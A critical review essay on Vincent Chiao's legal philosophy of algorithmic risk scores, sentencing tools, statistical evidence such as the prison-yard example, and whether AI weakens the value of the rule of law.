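Chiao would let accused people challenge the information that goes into a risk score but not the design of the tool. Canadian bail law doesn't tell judges how to weigh a criminal record against a stable home, and an accused person can't normally appeal just because another judge would have weighed them differently. Chiao sees no reason why due process should demand more when a tool weighs them. He would have a specialised regulator check the designs, since judges and defence lawyers are unlikely to have the statistical training.

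The Wisconsin Supreme Court made a similar distinction in the case of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors had charged over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The trial judge referred to a COMPAS score when sentencing him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because its method was a trade secret. The court answered that he could check the inputs, which came from public records and from Loomis himself, and that the judge remained free to disagree with the score.

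The court did set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and must give other reasons for the sentence. Reports that include a score must warn that:

- the method is secret;
- the score rests on group data and can't identify particular high-risk individuals;
- nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
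- its makers designed it for decisions that corrections officials take after sentencing.

The Harvard Law Review's comment, *State v. Loomis*, argues that the warnings are unlikely to change much. They don't tell judges how far to discount a score, and a high score may lead a judge to give a harsher sentence without noticing its influence. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, admitted that the court had struggled to understand COMPAS.

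All this supports Chiao's view that courts are poorly placed to evaluate such tools. But a design error affects every defendant the tool scores, unlike one judge's odd habits, which affect only that judge's cases. If there is no regulator, or the regulator misses the error, a defendant who isn't allowed to challenge the design has no remedy.

### Whether judges are easier to understand

Chiao thinks it is usually enough for experts to understand courtroom tools, just as most airline passengers couldn't explain how a plane flies. Some risk tools use fairly simple regression, which any statistician can follow. Neural networks are harder to defend, because even their designers may not know why a correlation holds. Chiao admits this is unsettling, but doubts that we understand judges much better, because a judge's public reasons may not be what produced the decision.

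He returned to the question in "Transparency at Sentencing: Are Human Judges More Transparent Than Algorithms?", a chapter in Ryberg and Roberts's *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In his own chapter, "Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency", Ryberg finds that critics often complain of opacity without saying exactly what is wrong with it. One plausible answer is that stated reasons are useful even when they aren't the real cause of a decision, because an appeal court can test whether they support it.

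Another objection draws on Antony Duff's communicative theory. Duff thinks punishment should convey censure that the offender can understand and take to heart, and a computer seems poorly suited to conveying it. Chiao replies that bail and policing come before any finding of guilt, so there is not yet anything to censure. At sentencing, a prediction may neither help nor hinder the communication of censure, and Duff himself allows some room for preventive aims. An algorithm that predicts proportionate sentences might even make the censure clearer by removing arbitrary variation.

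Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine* stresses that human judges can show empathy and address an offender as one moral agent to another. This is a good argument against replacing judges, but it has less force against the 2018 proposal, in which a judge still decides and explains the sentence.

### Sentencing people for their risk

Most of Chiao's defence of prediction concerns bail, but courts also use risk scores after conviction. *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests* (2026) reports that courts increasingly use tools, typically based on machine learning, to estimate whether a convicted person would reoffend on parole. The paper concludes that Peter Singer's ethics can justify these tools. Ryberg notes that courts in Malaysia, among other places, have used AI at sentencing.

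In *Does predictive sentencing make sense?*, Castro, Rubel and Schwartz (2024) argue that no plausible theory of punishment supports longer sentences for people with high risk scores. They begin with Paul Zilly, who was convicted in Wisconsin in 2013 of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The lawyers had agreed on a year in county jail. After seeing Zilly's risk score, the judge rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison.

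A consequentialist would have to show that the extra time does some good. Castro and colleagues cite a review estimating that additional imprisonment has about zero effect on American crime, because the harm prison does to prisoners' later conduct offsets the crimes it prevents. They also cite estimates that California's three-strikes law deters about 31,000 crimes a year at a cost of $4.6 billion, and that roughly the same money spent on police could prevent about a million. These are general estimates, and results for the highest-risk offenders could differ.

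Their retributive argument doesn't depend on such figures. A driver's likelihood of speeding again doesn't make the current offence worse.

If they are right, comparison with the status quo does not justify risk scores at sentencing. Judges are wrong to lengthen sentences for predicted crimes, and a tool that helps them do it more accurately is not an improvement. The argument doesn't apply to bail, because bail isn't punishment. It does seem to apply to Chiao's 2018 algorithm, even though that algorithm makes no forecast about the defendant. Judges often give longer sentences to people they consider dangerous, and an algorithm trained on those sentences would learn to recommend the same.

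### Disagreement about the aim

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making When Humans Disagree About Ends*, Brennan-Marquez and Chiao (2020) argue that disagreement about the purpose of a decision is a reason to delegate the decision to a machine, although many people think machines should handle only tasks whose purpose is uncontroversial. Suppose one judge cares most about deterrence and would give a robber 36 months, a second cares about desert and would give 24, and a third cares about rehabilitation and would give 12. The robber's sentence then depends on which judge hears the case. Repeat players such as prosecutors may learn the judges' habits, but most defendants cannot predict their sentence. A machine that combined the three views might recommend 24 months every time, and the robber could know this in advance.

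They claim only that predictability counts in favour of the algorithm, and that other considerations may outweigh it. They are right to limit the claim, because a compromise between incompatible aims may serve none of them. A 24-month sentence, for example, could be too short to deter anyone and too long for rehabilitation to succeed.

In their chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, Sigrid van Wingerden and Mojca Plesnicar object that a comparison with the status quo needs an ideal. Their own standard is legitimacy, and they ask whether human or machine judges are better able to reach a legitimate sentence. In *Artificial intelligence at sentencing*, Ryberg (2025) argues that plausible criteria for judging a sentencing algorithm presuppose a theory of how severely to punish, which philosophers have not yet developed far enough.

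The objection is weaker for bail than for sentencing. People who disagree about the ideal bail system can still agree that fewer missed court dates and less racial disparity, with no more people in jail, would be an improvement. Nobody can check whether a three-year sentence was right by looking at a later event, such as a missed court date. Greater consistency in sentencing is measurable, but whether it makes sentencing better depends partly on whether the sentences were roughly right to begin with.

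Chiao worries that the private companies that build most of these tools may not serve the public interest, especially since people in criminal courts are mostly poor and have little market power. He would have governments build the tools themselves or, more realistically, regulate them. He also calls the present system "deplorable", which makes it a low standard to improve on. He thinks using better predictions only to detain and sentence people more efficiently would waste them, because the same methods could identify people who need housing, counselling or drug treatment before they are in serious trouble.

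Castro and colleagues also think risk scores can be useful for deciding who gets help. They cite a study in which high-risk people who completed a cognitive behavioural programme had recidivism rates 50 percent lower than those who did not take part. Some of that difference may be due to the kind of people who finish such a programme.

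## Statistical evidence, explanation and the rule of law, from 2021

Chiao's papers on bail and sentencing mostly compared the results of algorithms with those of judges. In 2021 Chiao, François Tanguay-Renaud and Boris Babic announced a project on the rule of law in the algorithmic state, funded by the federal grant they held until 2024. The rule of law is the ideal that officials exercise power under general, known rules and not arbitrarily. A court that used an accurate tool could still fall short of this ideal, for instance if the people affected had no way to object.

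### Planning and contesting

A common defence of the rule of law is that people can plan their lives when they know the rules in advance. In *Hyperlexis and the Rule of Law* (2021), Chiao argues that the quantity of law in a modern state undermines this defence. Nobody who opens a café can learn every tax, employment, food safety and zoning rule that applies to it. Chiao proposes a "contestatory" conception, on which the rule of law requires an adequate opportunity to challenge the decisions officials make with their legal powers. He does not conclude that the rule of law and the regulatory state are incompatible.

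The café owner still loses something, because a chance to challenge a fine comes after the fine and doesn't help an owner who would have obeyed the rule if they had known about it. The conception fits discretionary decisions better, such as whether to grant a licence, because the owner could not have predicted those anyway. It also matters for algorithms, since a person can hardly challenge a decision without some idea of how it was made.

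### Who has to understand the tool

In 2019 Chiao argued that it is usually enough for experts to understand a courtroom tool. Chiao returned to the subject with Martin Heslop in "Explainability and the Epistemic Division of Labour in Adjudication" (2023). In an epistemic division of labour, people rely on what others know, as when a judge accepts a pathologist's finding on a cause of death without being able to repeat the tests. The title suggests that they ask who in a court needs to understand a tool, as well as how far anyone can.

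A defence lawyer can cross-examine the pathologist or call another one, but there may be no witness who can explain a neural network's result.

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, treat explanation as the means by which litigants contest the output of a court's AI. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to a meaningful explanation of the role that certain AI systems, including those that assist judges, played in a decision. The EU's Court of Justice has said that the main purpose of a similar right in data protection law is to let people contest decisions. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish general explanations, such as how developers tested a system, from specific ones, which give the grounds for a particular output. ADELE, a pilot system that predicts case outcomes for Italian and Bulgarian judges, offers only a general explanation, which is not enough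 for someone who thinks the prediction in their own case is wrong.

This is a problem for Chiao because it is close to his own contestatory conception, on which the rule of law requires a real chance to challenge official decisions. On that conception, understanding among experts isn't enough unless the litigant can call on those experts. Metikoš and van Domselaar add that contestation may matter even when it corrects no errors, because it shows respect for the litigant.

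But a bad explanation could make matters worse. Developers often explain a complex model by fitting a simpler one to its behaviour around a given case, and the simpler model can give plausible reasons that are not the real ones. Metikoš and van Domselaar report that Cohen and Babic, Chiao's colleague on the grant, have called such methods "fool's gold". A litigant might spend a hearing attacking a factor that barely affected the result. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) proposes asking instead whether good reasons support a model's outputs. If they do, the paper argues, people can trust the model even when nobody can explain it.

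Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that even if accuracy is all that matters, an accurate tool is not enough, because it often fails to produce accurate decisions. In one experiment, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5 percent of the time on their own and 53.9 percent with advice from a system that was 86 percent accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their first answer 72 percent of the time. In another experiment, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those who had a system with 85 percent accuracy did worse and put in less effort than those who had one with 75 percent.

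Chiao can accept these findings because he cares about the accuracy of verdicts, not just the accuracy of the tool. The findings also don't show that explanations would have helped, and Buijsman admits that the explanations now available for AI systems are usually inadequate. Buijsman would let opaque systems support a decision as long as a human can explain it without referring to the system. For example, a tool could point a judge to an overlooked precedent, which the judge could then give as the reason.

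### The Anodyne Thought and the Powerful Intuition

Better data, engineering and regulation might remove most bias, secrecy and opacity from algorithmic decisions. In *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, Chiao (2023) asks what objections would then remain. He doesn't share the feeling that replacing judges with algorithms is wrong in itself, but he looks for the best argument for that feeling.

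He begins with a claim he calls the Anodyne Thought, that there is always a reason to prefer accurate verdicts. Other considerations can outweigh this reason but never cancel it. For example, a court may exclude a true confession because the police extracted it by force, but losing an accurate verdict is still a reason against excluding it. So if an algorithm would make verdicts more accurate overall, that counts in its favour, though perhaps not enough to justify using it.

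Chiao contrasts this with the Powerful Intuition, that showing something is true of many people just like you is very different from showing it is true of you. Algorithms that learn from past cases seem not to reflect this difference, because they assess a person using other people's records. Chiao adds that, constitutionally, legislatures make general rules and courts apply them to particular people, so a court that considers only what is generally true seems to neglect its job.

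Chiao connected this with AI by describing language models as highly trained pattern-matchers, which name Neil Armstrong as the first person on the moon because those words are the most likely to come next. That description is dated, since models now work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A system that could check a witness's story against phone records would be using evidence about the defendant, so the Powerful Intuition would have less force against it than against a risk score.

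### One hundred prisoners

Chiao illustrates the intuition with an example from the literature on evidence. One hundred prisoners are in a prison yard. Ninety-nine attack a guard and one refrains, but no evidence shows which one. Prosecutors charge Jones, who was in the yard. The probability that he took part is 99 percent, yet many philosophers and legal theorists think a court should not convict him. The court has only bare statistical evidence, which gives the rate of guilt in a group without distinguishing between its members. These theorists would accept an eyewitness who identified Jones, even though eyewitnesses may be wrong more than 1 percent of the time.

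Chiao doubts that anyone can clearly separate statistical from individual evidence. Eyewitness testimony is useful only because people are generally good at recognising others. A judge who refuses bail to someone without a job relies on a generalisation about unemployed people, usually an untested one. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that evidence is individual when the defendant's own act caused it. But if Jones had stayed out of the attack, there would have been 98 attackers, so his act helped to cause the statistic too.

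Courts don't follow a consistent rule either. They convict on DNA matches, whose strength as evidence depends on how rare the profile is in a population. One American court revived a claim against a company that supplied 90 percent of a manufacturer's bolts, while another rejected a claim against a company that supplied 75 to 80 percent of the tyres sold at a shop.

People sometimes find it unjust when courts refuse to use statistics. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), McCleskey, who was on death row, presented an analysis showing that Georgia imposed the death penalty far more often on people who had killed white victims. The US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that, even if the analysis was sound, it did not show that any official had discriminated against McCleskey himself. The case is a good example of the harm that demanding individual proof can do. It doesn't quite settle the prison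 yard case, because McCleskey used statistics to resist punishment, while Jones's prosecutors use them to have him punished.

### Sensitivity and diagnosticity

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offer what Chiao considers probably the most sophisticated account of what is wrong with convicting Jones. They call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that their lottery ticket lost would believe this even if it had won, whereas someone who reads the winning number in a newspaper would almost certainly have found out about a win. Many people think that only the newspaper reader knows the ticket lost, even if a misprint is as unlikely as a win. A belief in Jones's guilt based on the numbers in the yard resembles the belief based on the lottery odds.

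Enoch and his colleagues object to statistical evidence in court because of the incentives it creates, and they don't say that every verdict must amount to knowledge. If presence in the yard is enough for a conviction, a prisoner gains nothing by staying out of the attack. Chiao answers that the size of this effect is an empirical question. Many people know little about how courts use evidence, and many refrain from assault because they think it is wrong. He concedes that companies with regular legal advice are likely to respond differently.

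His main reply is that sensitivity looks at one case and asks what would have happened if that case had been different. A method can do well on this test and still make more mistakes than its rival over many cases. Chiao's alternative, diagnosticity, is how well a method of forming beliefs tracks the truth in the long run. He borrows its measures from medical testing, where "sensitivity" has another meaning:

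sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives)

So sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Chiao takes a test with 90 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity and applies it to 1,000 people. The results depend on the base rate, meaning how many of them have the condition:

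| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 270 |
| False negatives | 10 | 30 |
| True negatives | 720 | 560 |
| False positives | 180 | 140 |
| Positive results that are right | 33% | 66% |
| Negative results that are right | 99% | 95% |

The test is the same in both columns, but a positive result is about twice as reliable when the condition is three times as common. The same should hold in court. Evidence that is usually accurate for both guilty and innocent people will support more wrongful convictions if the police charge people carelessly.

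### Enlarging the yard

Suppose a court convicts everyone who was in the yard. Among the 100 prisoners, this rule has perfect sensitivity, because it convicts all 99 attackers, but zero specificity, because it also convicts the one innocent man. Chiao replies that the result depends on whom the investigators first suspected. If they also suspected the 9,900 people in the nearby town, the rule clears 9,900 of the 9,901 innocent suspects. Chiao gives the specificity as 0.99, but his numbers make it about 0.9999.

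This doesn't answer the objection. Of the people convicted under the rule, 99 in 100 are guilty, as before, and the same innocent man goes to prison without anyone having tried to find out who he is. Chiao concedes that a method doesn't become acceptable just because it rules out many people who were never really in question. The larger population does show that being in the yard can be very informative. For an investigator who starts by suspecting everybody, it raises the probability of guilt from about 1 percent to 99 percent, though it is still useless for telling one prisoner in the yard from another.

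Chiao's better argument compares the results of the available policies. Convicting all 100 prisoners produces 99 correct verdicts and one wrongful conviction. Acquitting them all produces one correct verdict and 99 false acquittals (Chiao counts 100, overlooking the innocent man). The choice depends on how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. On the traditional view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, convicting everyone is the better policy.

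That comparison leaves out the option of looking for more evidence. Imagine ten such yards, with 990 attackers and 10 innocent prisoners, and witnesses who are right about nine in ten people in each group. If courts convict only the people the witnesses identify, they convict 891 attackers and one innocent prisoner. That gives 900 correct verdicts out of 1,000, whereas convicting everyone would give 990 but would convict all ten innocent prisoners. Relying on the witnesses therefore spares nine innocent people and lets 99 guilty ones go free, a ratio of 11 to one. Choosing between the two policies requires weighing these errors, not just counting correct verdicts. Someone who accepts the traditional ratio would narrowly prefer to convict everyone, while someone slightly more worried about innocent defendants would prefer to rely on the witnesses.

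### Who bears the errors

Another of Chiao's opponents, the philosopher Georgi Gardiner, argues that a court wrongs an innocent defendant if it relied on statistics and can only answer that it gets some cases right and others wrong. Chiao finds this mysterious. He argues that the conviction is wrong because the defendant is innocent, and that someone who sued over years in prison would hardly expect the damages to depend on the type of evidence.

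Jorgensen's 2021 account of individual treatment, published before Chiao's article, gives the worry a firmer basis. Jorgensen argues that a state may not treat some people's wrongdoing as a reason to impose extra burdens on others. The state may in principle use predictions, but only if people can know which factors count against them and can deliberately avoid those factors. It must also distribute any unavoidable burdens fairly or give the people who bear them benefits that outweigh them. Jorgensen concludes that these conditions rule out the most common uses of algorithms in bail decisions and in policing street crime, though they might allow some uses against white-collar crime.

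On this view, the innocent man in the yard has a clear complaint. He could not have avoided conviction by obeying the law, and he faces it only because of what the other 99 did. More accurate statistics about the yard would not change either fact.

Chiao says that the distribution of error matters, and he could treat its fairness as one of the values that sometimes outweigh accuracy. But the Anodyne Thought would then do little to support the bail tools he had defended earlier, since many of them rely on factors such as age. His best response is probably to compare the tools with the status quo. Judges also hold youth and unemployment against people, so much of what they do now seems to fail Jorgensen's conditions too.

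### Arbitrary power

The last argument Chiao examines is based on the rule of law. A. V. Dicey, a Victorian constitutional lawyer, praised the English common law courts as a check on arbitrary government. On this view, a court must make sure in every case that the law authorises what the state wants to do. If Jones did not attack the guard, the state has no power to punish him. A court that convicts on bare statistical evidence has established only that the state has the power to punish in most cases like his.

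One of Chiao's three replies is that accuracy remains valuable even if lawfulness is too. To reject the Anodyne Thought, a critic would have to give lawfulness in each case nearly absolute priority, and then a court that sometimes makes mistakes could never convict anyone. This reply is right, but it doesn't settle how large a gain in accuracy would justify giving up individual proof, and a critic could reasonably require a very large one.

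Chiao also points out that the rule of law requires courts to treat like cases alike, which they can't do without generalising. His example is Charles Shonubi, whom a jury convicted of smuggling heroin into the United States. To estimate how much Shonubi had brought in over eight trips, the trial court looked at the amounts other Nigerian couriers had carried through the same New York airport. It disregarded other facts, such as his job as a toll collector, because any comparison has to leave out some facts.

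The example helps Chiao less than it seems to. Jorgensen recounts that the appeal court sent the case back because the statistics concerned drug trafficking in general and not Shonubi. A court can use the duty to treat like cases alike to decide the sentence for a given quantity of heroin, but not to determine how much heroin Shonubi carried.

The remaining reply is that the argument overrates courts. Some legal traditions rely more on legislatures to restrain officials. Litigation is slow and expensive, and some people might find it more dignified to contest a minor charge without facing a judge. In the article on statistical evidence, Chiao imagines speed cameras so accurate that their accuracy would protect drivers from arbitrary tickets. If a driver challenged a ticket, courts would presume it was lawful. Chiao's 2023 paper with Alon Harel, on controlling online content before or after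 the fact, also concerns decisions that mostly never reach a court.

This supports automation but doesn't defend bare statistical evidence. A camera measures the speed of one car, and its reading would have changed if the driver had slowed down, so it passes the test that Enoch and his colleagues propose.

Chiao's Toronto colleague Smuha (2026), in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, describes harder cases, in which governments use algorithms to allocate welfare benefits and assess asylum applications. Smuha argued in a 2024 book that algorithmic regulation in the public sector erodes the rule of law. An asylum applicant cannot check a system's assessment of their story the way a driver can check their speed on a speedometer.

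### Whether AI makes rules less valuable

In February 2024 Chiao gave a lecture at Oxford, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, with the legal scholar Leah Trueblood as respondent. The lecture was open only to members of the university, and Oxford's abstract gives only an outline of the argument. Chiao lists a chapter of the same title for a 2025 volume, *Artificial Intelligence, Humans, and the Law*.

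Chiao's argument starts from human limits. People can remember and process only so much information, are prone to bias and favouritism, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. General rules help them work around these limits. Chiao thinks advanced AI systems do not have the same limits, and agents that lack them have less reason to value rules. If such systems can help people overcome their limits in other ways, the rule of law may become less valuable, as any technology does when something else does its job.

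A speed limit shows how this might work. A limit of 50 kilometres an hour is too high for a wet night and too low for an empty road at noon, but drivers can remember it and police can enforce it. A system with data on the weather, the traffic and the condition of every car could give each driver a separate limit that changed from minute to minute. This might reduce accidents and shorten journeys.

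The premise about bias is doubtful, since a system that learns from human decisions can pick up human prejudices. Even an unbiased system would have to govern people who still have their old limitations. Drivers with individual speed limits would find it hard to tell whether the system was treating them worse than their neighbours, because they would have no common rule to compare against.

Rules also restrain whoever is in charge, and Chiao's earlier work on prosecutors drew on Philip Pettit's objection to unchecked power. A system that chose the best speed limit for every car would still leave drivers dependent on the people who control it, unless drivers could challenge its decisions, as Chiao's contestatory conception requires.
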